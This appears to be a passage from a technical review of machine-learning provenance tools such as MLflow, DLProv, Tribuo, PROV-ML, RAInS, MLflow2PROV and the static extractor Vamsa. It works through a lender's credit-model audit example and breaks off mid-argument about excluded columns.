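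The database has a fixed place to record the split between training and test data, while MLflow does not. If Beck had drawn D4 from D3 in a script with these calls, the graph would contain the split and both resulting tables, and an auditor could see that D4 was not independent of D3. The calls add code to the script. In Pina's 27-line example, about five lines do the training and the rest are for provenance. A version for the Keras library needs only a list of settings and one call, but it works only with a specific version of Keras.

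### Provenance inside the model

MLflow and DLProv keep their records apart from the model file, so someone can copy the file and lose the history. Pocock (2021), in *Tribuo*, describes a Java library from Oracle Labs that stores the history inside the model object. When a program trains a model, Tribuo automatically adds:

- the location and hash of the training data, the number of examples and features, and how the program extracted and transformed the features
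- the training algorithm, its settings and any random seeds
- the operating system and type of machine.

Test results contain the provenance of both the model and the test data. The programmer writes no logging calls, because Tribuo's training functions accept only Tribuo datasets, which must already have provenance. Pocock says the overhead is low because small Java objects are quick to create, but reports no timings.

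To get this for M7, the lender would have to rewrite its training code in Java. Tribuo also tracks only what happens inside the library. If a separate Python script calculated `area_default_rate` and saved the result as a file, M7's recorded history would begin with that file. The record would end with the test, because Adler approved the model afterwards, outside the library.

A model that contains its own history may disclose file locations and other details to anyone who receives it. Tribuo can replace the history with a hash that points to a full copy in an outside database. This keeps the details confidential, but the lender again depends on a separate store.

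### Watching the file system

The Hopsworks platform records file operations, so engineers don't have to change their training code. Ormenisan, Ismail and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Provenance for Machine Learning Artifacts*, explain the process:

1. Each program accesses files with a certificate that contains a user ID and an application ID.
2. The file system logs every operation that creates, reads, updates or deletes a file, and numbers the operations on each file so that their order is clear.
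3. Hopsworks infers dependencies from the log. If R17 read `features.csv` and wrote `m7.bin`, it treats the first as an input to the second.
4. It identifies models, features and experiments by the folders that hold them. Users can label other files by hand.

The name in such a log is better evidence than MLflow's user tag because it comes from the certificate that gave the program access. The method also records files that an engineer would have forgotten to log.

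Ormenisan and colleagues assume that all inputs and outputs are files, so the log would miss data that a program fetched directly from an outside database. If one program prepared D3 and trained M7 without saving the prepared table, the log would show `applications.csv` going in and M7 coming out, but not which columns the program dropped. It would also list any files that the program opened but never used. The engineers don't have to change their code, but the lender has to move its work to Hopsworks.

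*Time Travel and Provenance for Machine Learning Pipelines*, a 2020 follow-up by Ormenisan, Meister and colleagues, replaces hooks in application code with change data capture, a standard way of collecting changes from storage systems. The paper gives no figure for how much this slows programs down. Researchers including Katz and Marinov point out that system-level collectors slow programs down, and that earlier studies measured the slowdown with benchmarks too different to compare.

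### The cost in time and storage

Pina measured how much DLProv and MLflow slow down training on a computer with two graphics processors (GPUs). Each configuration ran ten times with no capture, with DLProv and with MLflow. The percentages are the extra time compared with no capture.

| Training task | Epochs | DLProv | MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50 | 1.39% | 5.84% |
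| Small network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 1.39% | 4.49% |
| ResNet50 network, photographs (CIFAR-100) | 50 | 1.00% | 4.27% |
| ResNet50 network, photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 0.52% | 5.67% |

MLflow was slower than DLProv in all four tests, so the ranking is probably right for this machine, although it comes from DLProv's developer. The exact figures are less reliable. In early runs with the photographs, training took longer without capture than with DLProv. Pina fixed this by controlling which processor cores the program used, but the longest test without capture still had a standard deviation of 22 seconds.

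Padovani and colleagues timed yProv4ML on the same digits. They compared three kinds of runs: those that saved only the model's weights, those that used yProv4ML's default settings, and those that also recorded all the hardware measurements. The last kind took longest, while memory use differed little in a 15-epoch test. They present the timings in a chart without percentages and list lower overhead as a goal for future work.

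Souza, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning*, tested ProvLake, a PROV-based capture system, on their seismic data. The training script made a capture call at the start and end of every batch of data, producing about 15,000 records per training job. In the fastest configuration, ProvLake added 8.6 seconds (0.67%) to a 21.3-minute run. This figure is the median of at least ten repetitions.

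The cluster had 946 GPUs, but the test used at most 48. As the researchers increased the number of parallel jobs from one to eight, each on its own machine, the times stayed mostly between 21.4 and 21.6 minutes. This is good evidence that ProvLake can handle eight parallel jobs, but it does not show how ProvLake would perform with the whole cluster in use.

The low figure depends on sending records in groups of 50. Sending them one at a time was about 7% slower according to the paper's text, but its chart ends at 22 minutes, which would mean less than 3%. Records waiting in a group may be lost if the program crashes. Also saving a copy to disk made a difference of less than 0.1%, so the copy is worthwhile for a compliance record.

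None of these percentages applies directly to R17, which took 42 seconds. A tool that needed three seconds to start would add 7% to the run, a delay too short to matter to the lender. Storage can matter more when a tool logs measurements at every step. Padovani and colleagues report that one yProv4ML record took up 39.82 MB as PROV-JSON. Moving the measurements into Zarr or NetCDF, two formats for numerical data, reduced the total to 2.74 MB or 2.35 MB. Ordinary compression achieved much of the same saving, reducing the JSON file to 8.65 MB.

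### Recording individual cells

Logs that record only whole datasets cannot show which applicants influenced a particular value of `area_default_rate`. In *Fine-grained Provenance for High-quality Data Science*, Chapman, Missier and colleagues (2021) analyse typical data preparation operations and generate provenance for individual elements of a dataset. Each kind of operation has its own pattern of links. For example, filling in a missing income with the column's average would link the new value to every income used to calculate the average.

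Pina describes the resulting tool, DPDS, as automatic, but it works only on data in pandas, Python's usual library for tables. It does not record earlier steps, such as the database query that selected the applicants. DLProv, which covers training, can link its records to DPDS's data preparation records through a record identifier that both databases store. A reader can then trace M7 back to a prepared row and from there to the original application.

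The 4.4 million cell-level links for D3's preparation would take up about 310 MB as plain text, at roughly 70 characters each. The 12 column-level links would take up less than 1 KB. D3 has 480,000 values and would need about 4 MB at eight bytes each, so the cell-level links would be some 80 times larger than the table. A tool that wrote 100,000 links a second would need 44 seconds to record them, slightly longer than R17 itself.

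Much of this is repetition. The 50 applicants in a postcode share one average, yet the record links each of their rows separately to the same 100 cells. Recording each average once, as an entity in its own right, gives a much smaller graph:

| Links | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| From each postcode's average to the cells behind it | 800 × 100 | 80,000 |
| From each prepared row to its postcode's average | 40,000 × 1 | 40,000 |
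| From each unchanged value to its original | 40,000 × 10 | 400,000 |
| Total | | 520,000 |

Each of the ten unchanged columns needs only one statement that every value passes to the same row of the new table. These ten statements would replace the last 400,000 links and leave 120,010 entries, and a reader could still trace any cell.

The lender may not need to store even these. If it keeps D3, the code at `4f2a9c1` and the same software versions, it can rerun the preparation and generate the cell links on request. This becomes unreliable once the lender erases an applicant from D3, because the postcode's average may change. Before the erasure, the lender should therefore record any cell links that it expects to need and may lawfully keep.

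## Converting MLflow and Git histories into a standard graph

MLflow's log holds R17's settings and scores, while Git holds the script that calculated `area_default_rate` and the name of the person who committed it. Beck can connect the two for M7 by copying the commit hash from the run and looking it up in the repository. But suppose the lender's credit-card team trains its own models from the same repository and logs them to a separate MLflow server. If Adler finds a mistake in the preparation script at `4f2a9c1`, someone has to search both servers and match the results to Git by hand.

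*Provenance Supporting Hyperparameter Analysis* points out that machine learning platforms represent provenance differently, so their histories are hard to compare. Pape, Knodel and Starke note in *Documenting ML Experiments in HELIPORT* that trackers cover only the machine learning part of an experiment. In *Provenance Graph Integration in Scientific Machine Learning Multi-workflows*, Pina, Dias and colleagues describe projects split across separate notebooks, which limits end-to-end queries.

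One remedy is to translate every tool's history into PROV and search the combined graph. The translations have to use the same terms for the same things, so the first step is to choose a shared vocabulary.

### Choosing a vocabulary

Plain PROV can link R17 to its data and to M7, but it has no term for a hyperparameter, a setting such as `max_depth` that the engineer chooses before training. One team might record `max_depth` as an attribute of the run and another as a separate entity. A query written for the first team's graph would then miss the second team's settings.

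ML Schema, developed by a W3C community group, supplies terms for runs, algorithms, hyperparameter settings and model evaluations. Souza and colleagues considered it insufficient by itself because it does not clearly separate what was planned from what happened, or training from validation and testing, and does not cover data from earlier stages such as cleaning.

Their own vocabulary, PROV-ML, combines PROV with ML Schema and has separate terms for plans and executions. M7's record would use a `LearningHyperParameter` for the `max_depth` parameter that training takes, and a `LearningHyperParameterSetting` for the value R17 used, 3. Each stage has its own type, so the record would attach `D3_features` to training and D4 to testing.

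The graph in the researchers' seismic project grew to about 30 million triples, each stating a relation between a subject and an object. In a follow-up study, Souza and colleagues found that PROV-ML made queries about ten times faster under certain workloads.

PROV-ML can describe the training plan in detail, but it has no specific term for an approval that the lender's rules require. If Adler's approval were missing from the graph, a reader could not tell whether she had skipped the review or the model had never needed one. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen designed two vocabularies for this kind of problem. *The System Accountability Ontology* (Markovic, Naja and Edwards, 2020) presents the general one, SAO. The other, RAInS, extends SAO for AI systems.

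*A Semantic Framework to Support AI System Accountability and Audit* (Naja, Markovic and colleagues) describes two linked parts of SAO. An accountability plan lists the information that people should collect, and an accountability trace holds what they collected. The lender's plan could contain the action "approve the model", with an approval record as its expected result and the validator as the permitted agent. If version 8 went into service without Adler's approval, software could report that nothing in the trace matched the planned approval record.

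Naja, Markovic and colleagues (*Using Knowledge Graphs to Unlock Practical Collection, Integration, and Audit*, 2022) compiled 127 questions to decide what RAInS should cover. They drew on regulators, professional bodies, earlier research and several use cases, including loan approval. The questions they added themselves include who approved each component, who checked whether it complied with the law, and why the finished system differed from its design. Naja, Markovic and Edwards (*The RAInS Ontology*) later extended RAInS to cover deployment and operation.

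The 2022 paper compares RAInS with three documentation frameworks, Datasheets, Model Cards and FactSheets, and concludes that RAInS covers everything they do and more. This compares only scope, and does not show that a busy team would answer 127 questions, many of which only a person can answer. *The Accountability Fabric* (Markovic, Naja and colleagues, 2021) offers tools for creating and auditing the records. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) includes SAO and RAInS among several strong but partial vocabularies.

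The table shows how each vocabulary would handle two facts about M7.

| Vocabulary | Beck set `max_depth` to 3 | Adler approved M7 |
|---|---|---|
| PROV | An attribute or entity that the lender has to name | An activity and an agent |
| ML Schema | A hyperparameter setting of a run | No specific term |
| PROV-ML | A setting of the training stage, linked to its definition | PROV's general terms |
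| SAO and RAInS | Part of the information about the model | A planned action, its result and an accountable person |

The lender can mix PROV-ML, SAO and RAInS because all three extend PROV. It could use PROV-ML for R17 and SAO for the approval, and still follow PROV's basic relations from one to the other.

### The AI Model Passport

In *AI Model Passport*, medical researchers Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe a record that combines PROV, ML Schema and DCAT, W3C's vocabulary for data catalogues. They developed it in ProCAncer-I, an EU prostate cancer project with more than 14,300 patient cases and 9.5 million magnetic resonance images.

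The AIPassport software connects MLflow to Git and DVC, a tool for versioning datasets and pipelines. The developer writes a file that lists each stage with its inputs, outputs, parameters and command. AIPassport then runs the stages and records them. In an example with a model that outlines prostate lesions, separate stages converted the hospital's image files, processed them and prepared the training data. The record has a hash of every script, dataset and output, including those from the stages before training.

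For M7, the lender would declare `prepare` as a stage with D3 as its input and `D3_features` as its output. The record would then include the step that calculated the postcode average, which MLflow's automatic logging left out. But it would still link only whole tables, so a reader would have to open the script to find out what happened to the postcode.

The passport can also record details of manual work, such as who outlined a lesion on an image, how many years of experience that person had and whether anyone checked the result. If another AI model drew the outline, the record can link to that model's own passport. Developers have to enter some facts themselves, including the model's purpose, licence, owner and possible threats such as bias or misuse.

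To limit storage, Kalokyri and colleagues keep metadata for the final model but not for the other training runs, which is questionable for audit. If Beck had trained 40 models and chosen the one that scored best on D4, the test result would probably be too optimistic, and an auditor could not see why from the final model's record alone.

The researchers conclude that AIPassport reduces documentation work, but they do not measure by how much. AIPassport did not yet monitor deployed models or support training across several institutions. The researchers call it open source, although only project members could access the code when the paper appeared.

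### How MLflow2PROV builds a graph

AIPassport records a pipeline as it runs, so it is too late to use it for R17. MLflow2PROV converts existing histories. Marius Schlegel and Kai-Uwe Sattler presented it at a database workshop in 2023 and published a related paper, *Extracting Provenance of Machine Learning Experiment Pipeline Artifacts*, the same year.

The conversion has three steps, according to a set of online notes titled *MLFlow2PROV*:

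1. The tool reads the Git repository and puts its history into an intermediate form. Git can supply each commit's author, time and changed files.
2. It does the same for MLflow, which holds the runs, their settings and outputs, and the registry's models and versions.
3. It builds PROV graphs from both.

The tool has a template for each kind of event. A commit becomes an activity with an author and new file versions, and a run becomes an activity with inputs and outputs. The `RegisteredModelVersionDeletion` template covers the removal of a version from the registry. PROV has a relation for this, `wasInvalidatedBy`, which links an entity to the activity after which it was no longer available.

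The *mlflow2prov* README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists six commands, which users can chain so that each passes its result to the next.

| Command | What it does | How the lender might use it |
|---|---|---|
| `extract` | Reads a repository and an MLflow server | Once for each team's server |
| `load` | Reads existing provenance files | To add last year's export |
| `transform` | Replaces user details with pseudonyms or removes duplicates | Before sharing a copy |
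| `merge` | Combines several graphs into one | To search both teams' models together |
| `save` | Writes the graph to one or more files | To keep a dated copy |
| `statistics` | Prints counts of the graph's contents | To compare the export with the registry |

For the two teams, the chain could look like this, with the servers' addresses stored in two variables:

```
mlflow2prov \
  extract --repository_path /repos/scoring --mlflow_url "$LOANS" \
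  extract --repository_path /repos/scoring --mlflow_url "$CARDS" \
  merge \
  transform --eliminate_duplicates \
  save --output history --format rdf --format provn \
  statistics --resolution fine --format table
```

Both `extract` commands read the same repository, so every commit enters the chain twice. The README's example runs `transform` before `merge`, while the copies are still in separate graphs. Merging first is safer here because the statistics could otherwise count each commit twice.

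The `save` command can write five formats. PROV-N is the easiest to read, JSON and XML are suited to use by other programs, and Graphviz can turn DOT into diagrams. RDF, a W3C format made up of triples, suits databases queried with SPARQL, W3C's query language. The project also has example scripts for loading graphs into Neo4j, a graph database with its own query language, Cypher.

A lender that exports its history every month can put the same commands in a configuration file and keep the file in Git. Auditors can then see which settings produced each export.

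### M7's commit and run in PROV

The listing below is a simplified conversion of the commit, R17 and the registration of M7 as version 7 of `credit`. A dash marks a value left blank. Real output would have longer identifiers and many more attributes.

```
// from Git
agent(Jonas_Beck)
activity(commit_4f2a9c1, 2026-02-10T11:20:00, 2026-02-10T11:20:00)
entity(code_4f2a9c1)
wasAssociatedWith(commit_4f2a9c1, Jonas_Beck, -)
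wasGeneratedBy(code_4f2a9c1, commit_4f2a9c1, -)

// from MLflow
agent(jbeck)
activity(R17, 2026-02-10T14:02:10, 2026-02-10T14:02:52)
entity(D3_features)
entity(M7)
wasAssociatedWith(R17, jbeck, -)
used(R17, D3_features, -)
used(R17, code_4f2a9c1, -)      // from the run's commit tag
wasGeneratedBy(M7, R17, -)

activity(register_7)
entity(credit_v7)
used(register_7, M7, -)
wasGeneratedBy(credit_v7, register_7, -)
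```

The commit appears both as an activity (Beck saving the code) and as an entity (the saved code). Only the line `used(R17, code_4f2a9c1, -)` connects the Git half to the MLflow half.

Adler wants to know which registered versions came from the faulty code. In SPARQL, words that start with a question mark are variables that the database fills in. The prefix `prov:` marks PROV's terms, and `ex:` marks the lender's own identifiers. The prefix definitions are omitted here.

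```
SELECT ?version ?run
WHERE {
  ?run          prov:used            ex:code_4f2a9c1 .
  ?model        prov:wasGeneratedBy  ?run .
  ?registration prov:used            ?model .
  ?version      prov:wasGeneratedBy  ?registration .
}
```

On the merged graph, the query would return version 7 of `credit` with R17, plus any version the credit-card team had trained from the same commit. It would miss a model trained from the next commit, even if that commit still contained the same faulty script. Adler therefore needs to search for every commit from the one that introduced the mistake up to the one that corrected it, and Git can list them.

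The query uses only PROV's core relations, so it could work on another tool's output if that tool described registration in the same way. A query about `max_depth` is less portable because MLflow2PROV has its own model of Git and MLflow events, and a search for PROV-ML's `LearningHyperParameterSetting` would find nothing in a graph that used a different term. Sharing PROV as a base therefore makes the tools' records only partly interoperable. Padovani and colleagues cite both MLflow2PROV and PROV-ML among the systems that extend PROV for particular uses, and consider interoperability fundamental because those uses vary so much.

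### Names, duplicates and pseudonyms

Beck is in the listing twice because Git stores the name an engineer configured and MLflow stores a login. Removing duplicates helps with repeated copies of the same item, but software needs extra information to establish that `Jonas_Beck` and `jbeck` are the same person. The online notes mention merging duplicate agents, but the README's example has no list of aliases. The lender should prepare its own list and apply it to the graph.

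This matters most when the lender uses pseudonyms. The graph contains personal data about staff, and the lender may want to hide their names before giving a copy to a contractor or research partner. With the option `--use_pseudonyms`, `transform` replaces the user details. If Beck still has two identities at that point, he could end up with two pseudonyms. If he also trained a model under his login and then approved it under his Git name, a check that the trainer and the approver were different people would pass, and readers of the copy couldn't see that the original names were similar.

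Pseudonyms give limited protection because the graph still contains the commit hash `4f2a9c1`, which anyone with access to the repository can use to look up the author. Names may also remain in commit messages and file paths. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data are still personal data if someone can use additional information to link them to a person.

The AI Act requires responsible persons to sign test reports, so the lender should keep a version with real names as its own record and use pseudonyms only in copies. It should also use one pseudonym per person throughout each copy, so that the recipient can follow an engineer's work from commit to run.

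### Gaps in the source histories

A converter can copy only what Git and MLflow already hold. R17's log does not link `area_default_rate` to `postcode`, so the graph doesn't either. Git holds the script that calculated the average, but MLflow2PROV records the script as a file with a history and does not analyze what the code does to each column.

Adler's approval is missing too, unless she recorded it in one of the two tools. If she reviewed M7 on GitLab, a code-hosting and review platform, the lender could try gitlab2prov, which Ecosyste.ms describes as a tool for extracting provenance from GitLab projects. MLflow2PROV can load other PROV files and merge them with its own. The two graphs will connect only where they use the same identifier for the same commit, so someone may have to change some identifiers first.

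The commit tag links R17 to its code. MLflow adds this tag when someone runs a script from a Git repository, but not when the same code runs in a notebook. Without the tag, R17 and the commit would both be in the graph but unconnected, and Adler's query would leave out M7 without warning. Beck could also break the link later by combining several commits into one, which can remove `4f2a9c1` from the repository. The lender can prevent this by forbidding changes to the history of its main branch.

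The link between a run and a registered version can also be missing. In MLflow, a version has a run ID if its files came from a run on the tracking server. If Beck trained M7 on another machine and uploaded the file, version 7 might not be linked to a run. Before relying on the graph, the lender should search it for runs without a commit and versions without a run.

### Deleted model versions

Suppose version 6 of `credit` performed badly in some postcodes and someone deleted it a week before Adler's review. An auditor would want to know who deleted it, when, and what the tests had found. MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* presents deletion as an ordinary operation users can perform on screen or from a program.

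MLflow2PROV has a template for this event, but it could not read deleted versions from standard MLflow 2.5.0. Schlegel wrote two small patches to MLflow's code that made deleted versions readable in both file-based and database-backed registries. The README also mentions issue 8225, which reported the problem to MLflow's developers. A lender that applied the patches would have to explain to an auditor why it had altered the software that stores its evidence.

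According to one engineer's notes, *MLFlow important notes*, most deletions in MLflow only change an item's status, and version numbers are not reused. A jump from version 5 to version 7 would therefore show that version 6 had once existed. A blog post by claudia says that deleting a whole registered model is final, and that the command `mlflow gc` permanently removes runs that users have already deleted. The post's example runs this command regularly to remove anything deleted more than 30 days earlier.

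These sources are informal, and MLflow's behaviour may differ between versions. The lender can test this by registering a dummy model version, deleting it, and checking whether the version, its run ID and the time of deletion are still readable. It should do this before choosing a converter, because a working template won't help if the registry has discarded that information.

Exporting the graph every night and keeping the old copies is safer. If version 6 is in Monday's export but not Tuesday's, it was deleted between the two exports. Finding out who deleted it would still require the server's access logs.

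### Upkeep and newer tools

MLflow2PROV looks dormant. Ecosyste.ms lists no releases, five stars, one fork and a last code change more than two years ago. The tool requires Python 3.10 or 3.11. The patches for MLflow 2.5.0 may not apply to the current version, 3.18.0, which Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026) dates to 4 November 2026. The converter also predates MLflow 3's logged models, so without an update it is likely to miss their links to training and test runs.

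The lender's dummy-version test would show whether current MLflow, as installed there, returns deleted versions without a patch. If it does, updating the converter would be easier, since nobody would have to modify the registry.

The plug-in that Padovani and colleagues were developing for MLflow is now available. HPCI Lab's *yProv4ML MLflow Plugin*, at version 0.2.0, requires a single change to a training script. The engineer adds `yprov+` to the start of the address where MLflow stores its logs:

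```
mlflow.set_tracking_uri("yprov+file:///data/mlruns")
```

The rest of the MLflow code stays the same, and the plug-in automatically writes a PROV-JSON file for the experiment. This would suit Beck better than rewriting R17's script with yProv4ML's own calls. But the plug-in works while code runs, so it does not convert old runs. Its documentation also does not mention reading Git's history or recording deletions from the registry. The installation instructions still contain the placeholder `yourusername` in the repository URL, a sign that the project is at an early stage.

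Dass's thesis, *Building Bridges in Research* (2025), covers more sources by combining metadata from MLflow, GitHub and a research database. It maps the metadata to PROV and other vocabularies and lets users query the result in SPARQL. MLflow makes part of the collection semi-automatic, and the exported records include justifications, training settings and details of the software environment.

None of these tools has much of a track record in commercial use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical methods for responsible AI, including provenance records and model passports, and found many prototypes and designs but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings.

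For M7, the lender could reasonably write its own small converter. The converter would need to handle only a few kinds of event, and programs can read both Git and MLflow histories. Schlegel and Sattler's templates are a useful starting point. The lender would have to maintain the converter for as long as it used MLflow, but the PROV files it had already exported would remain readable if it later changed trackers.

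## Recovering data use from existing code

Even with M7's history in PROV, someone still has to read the preparation script to find out what happened to `postcode`. Static extraction automates that reading. It analyzes the code without running it and infers which data the code would use, so it needs no logging calls and can cover scripts written years ago.

Old code often cannot be rerun with logging switched on. *CRABS* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt by other researchers to run 863,878 Python notebooks (documents that mix code with text and results) from GitHub. Only 24% ran without errors, and the failures were mostly due to missing software or data.

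Researchers at Microsoft and two US universities built a static extractor called Vamsa to recover data use from existing code. *Vamsa* (Namaki, Floratou and colleagues, 2020) begins with a survey of people at seven big-data companies who clean data or build or deploy models. Of these, 88% thought tracking the link between data and models would help with debugging, 69% with sharing models, 56% with compliance and 56% with fairness. Most said their teams spent several hours a week finding out which files and columns had gone into a model. The researchers do not report how many people responded, so the percentages are only a rough guide to demand.

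### The task

Vamsa looks for every triple ⟨M, D, C⟩ in a script. M is a model the script trains. D is the data used to train it, such as a file or a database table. C is the set of columns in D from which the script derives the model's features and labels.

For M7, D is `/data/applications.csv` and C should contain all twelve columns except `national_id`. The postcode belongs in C because the script derives `area_default_rate` from it.

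The triple names columns but not what the script did with them. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed, 2026) makes this point about Vamsa. At best, Vamsa could report that M7 depends on `postcode`, and a reader would still need the code to learn that the script took an average.

### The heart-disease script

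Namaki and colleagues explain the method with a short script written for a competition on Kaggle, a site where data scientists share code and data. The script reads `heart_disease.csv`, chooses columns, splits the rows into training and validation sets, and trains a classifier named `clf` with the CatBoost library. These are the lines that choose the columns, with new comments:

```
# line 5: keep all rows, and the columns from position 3 to the end
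train_df2 = train_df.iloc[:, 3:].values
# line 6: remove two columns and keep the rest as features
train_x = train_df2.drop(['ID', 'SSN'], axis=1)
# line 7: take one column as the label
train_y = train_df2['Target']
```

The researchers expect the answer to be the model `clf`, the file `heart_disease.csv`, and every column from position 3 onwards except `SSN`, the patient's social security number. Python counts from 0, so position 3 is the fourth column.

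The printed code drops `ID` and `SSN`, but its explanation and the drawing of the script's graph show it dropping `Target` and `SSN`. If the code is right, `Target` is both a feature and the label, so the model receives the answer as an input and its validation score is worthless. An extractor ought to report this error. If the explanation is right, the error disappears, but `ID` may be among the features.

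Neither version would run, because the `.values` at the end of line 5 turns the table into a plain array with no column names or `drop` method, and Python would stop with an error at line 6. The `.values` is probably a slip in a printed example, and deleting it fixes the error. But Vamsa's method does not depend on the script working, so it could produce a triple for a model that never existed. The lender would also need R17's log to show that the code ran and produced M7.

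### From code to a graph

Vamsa first parses the script into an abstract syntax tree, which breaks each statement into its parts. It then describes each operation as a quadruple (I, c, p, O), where I is the inputs, c the caller, p the operation and O the outputs. The caller is the object before the dot, such as `clf` in `clf.fit(...)`. If an operation has no named output, Vamsa creates a temporary one.

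| What the statement does | Inputs | Caller | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file | `'heart_disease.csv'` | `pd` | `read_csv` | A temporary table, which becomes `train_df` |
| Trains the model | `train_x2`, `train_y2`, validation set | `clf` | `fit` | `tmp_fit` |

Vamsa joins the quadruples that share a variable into a graph. Its nodes are variables and operations, and each edge is typed as input, caller or output. Following the edges back from `fit` leads to the CSV file, but the graph does not yet identify `clf` as a model or `train_x2` as features.

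### The knowledge base

Function names alone cannot show what role data plays in a script. Several libraries have a function called `fit`, and scikit-learn's version takes one input for clustering but two for classification. A call to `read_csv` may also come too early in a script to show whether the table will become training data.

Vamsa therefore looks functions up in a knowledge base. These are three of its entries, slightly simplified:

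| Library | Caller | Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | None | `CatBoostClassifier` | A hyperparameter | Model |
| CatBoost | Model | `fit` | Features, labels, validation sets | Trained model |
| scikit-learn | None | `train_test_split` | Features, labels, share to hold out | Features, validation features and so on |

Namaki and colleagues filled the knowledge base by hand. Supporting another library requires new entries but no changes to the algorithms or the users' scripts.

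### Labelling the variables

Labels spread through the graph in both directions. In the heart-disease script, the process goes like this:

1. Vamsa starts at the import of CatBoost and moves forward to `CatBoostClassifier`. The knowledge base gives the output as a model, so `clf` gets the label "model".
2. It moves on to `fit`. Because the caller is a CatBoost model, the knowledge base identifies `train_x2` as features and `train_y2` as labels.
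3. Each new label on an input starts a backward pass. From `train_x2`, Vamsa reaches `train_test_split`, whose output it now knows to be features, so it labels the input `train_x` as features too.
4. It continues back to `drop` and labels the table on which the script called it.

Vamsa repeats this process from every import until it finds no new labels. The backward passes label the table returned by `read_csv`, because that label depends on how the script later uses the table.

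### Included and excluded columns

The last component, the provenance tracker, searches the labelled graph for operations that select columns. For each such operation, a second table in the knowledge base lists whether it removes columns and which edges to follow to find the columns' names or positions.

`drop` removes columns, so Vamsa uses the rule for `drop` to follow the input edge back to the names in the list and adds them to an exclusion set, C−. The square brackets in line 5 keep columns, so Vamsa uses their rule to find the two ends of the range, 3 and no upper limit, and adds [3, ∞) to an inclusion set, C+. It handles labels in the same pass, which is how it includes `Target` in the result.

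If `drop` removes `Target` and `SSN`, as described in the explanation, the features come from [3, ∞) − {`Target`, `SSN`}. Adding the label `Target` back gives the expected answer, [3, ∞) − {`SSN`}.

The script doesn't establish whether `SSN` was ever in the range, because it doesn't contain the table's schema, the ordered list of its columns. If `SSN` was the file's second column, line 5 had already removed it, but if it was the last, only `drop` excluded it.

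The same gap could be a serious problem for M7. Suppose `national_id` and `postcode` are the first two columns of D3, and a script excludes both by selecting `d3.iloc[:, 2:]`. If a colleague later exports the file with a `branch` column at the front, the same code includes `postcode`. The extracted range is [2, ∞) in both cases. The lender would have to compare it with the header of the exact file that the run used, but R17's log does not contain that header because its schema describes the prepared table. A script that only drops columns has a similar problem, since its features are whatever columns remain.

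### Accuracy and coverage

Namaki and colleagues tested Vamsa on about 26,000 scripts, of which 24,800 were notebooks from GitHub and 1,200 came from Kaggle. They kept only scripts with valid Python 3 syntax and training terms, such as `fit`, used by popular libraries in the knowledge base. A company that relied on less common libraries would probably get worse results.

The Vamsa paper measured accuracy on 150 scripts from each collection, using correct answers worked out by hand. Precision is the share of reported columns that were correct, and recall is the share of correct columns that Vamsa reported.

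| Columns | Kaggle precision | Kaggle recall | Notebook precision | Notebook recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded from features | 99.11% | 97.72% | 94.83% | 96.58% |
| Included in features | 91.37% | 92.89% | 90.54% | 94.08% |
| Used as labels | 95.47% | 95.67% | 90.36% | 90.78% |

Exclusions are easier to find because people make them with a few functions such as `drop` and `pop`. Vamsa identified every model correctly but misidentified a few training datasets. Those scripts joined the test and training data to transform them together, then split them again, and Vamsa mistook the test data for the training data. An auditor checking that D4 was not used to train M7 would run into this case.

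The researchers chose the 300 scripts so that Vamsa gave output for all of them. The accuracy figures therefore exclude every script on which it failed completely. Coverage, the share of scripts for which a component produced any result, comes from the full collections:

| Result | Kaggle | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| A graph of the script | 89.69% | 97.08% |
| At least one model | 91.88% | 96.93% |
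| At least one training dataset | 85.15% | 88.12% |
| At least one set of columns | 80.85% | 74.48% |

On Kaggle, Vamsa apparently found models in more scripts than it could turn into graphs, which should be impossible if both percentages have the same base. Namaki and colleagues do not explain this. The last row is the one that matters for compliance. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) gives Vamsa's coverage as 74.48% to 97.08%, but the 97.08% is only for building the graph.

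Multiplying column coverage by recall for included features gives a rough end-to-end figure:

- Kaggle: 0.8085 × 0.9289 ≈ 75%
- Notebooks: 0.7448 × 0.9408 ≈ 70%

If the lender ran Vamsa over similar scripts, the tool might find about seven in ten of the feature columns. This figure is rough. Some of the uncovered scripts select no features, and others train no model, because `fit` was used for something else or the training lines were commented out. Counting these as failures understates Vamsa's coverage. But the figure could also be too high, because a script counts as covered if Vamsa finds any set of columns, and recall in the hand-checked sample may not hold for the rest.

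The genuine failures had several causes:

- Vamsa did not support some Python constructs, including dictionary and set comprehensions and formatted strings.
- Some scripts imported everything from a module with `*`, so Vamsa could not tell which library a function belonged to.
- In a few scripts it could not follow a module's alias, although the heart-disease script itself imports CatBoost as `cb`.
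- Some training data was typed directly into the script, so there was no file to find.
- The knowledge base lacked a function or a rule.
- Some scripts chose columns by their contents, for example keeping any column with at least N non-zero values.

Better software or more entries would fix most of these problems, but reading code cannot fix the last one, because the choice depends on the data.

Vamsa took 0.9 seconds on average, and 3.9 at most, to check scripts of 600 to 900 lines. At one second each, a lender could check 10,000 scripts in under three hours and repeat the check whenever the code changes.

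### When an excluded column survives

Namaki and colleagues also describe a case from Microsoft's data platform, which runs over half a million jobs a day. A model there identifies why recurring jobs slow down. An engineer found that one column of the job logs was corrupt and had to work out which of the hundreds of teams reading those logs every day used it. Given the model's training script, Vamsa correctly identified the columns the model used, including the corrupt one. This was a test on one script already known to be affected. The researchers suggest running Vamsa across a whole organisation to warn teams automatically, but do not report doing so.

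A simplified version of the training script shows a weakness in the idea of an excluded column. The script computes a new feature, `SuccessfulVertices`, from three columns. A vertex here is one unit of a job's work. If T is the total number of vertices, R the number revoked and F the number failed, the feature is

s = (T − R − F) / T

The script then drops T and the label `reason` from the features but keeps R, F and s. T is still there in all but name, because rearranging the formula gives

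T = (R + F) / (1 − s)

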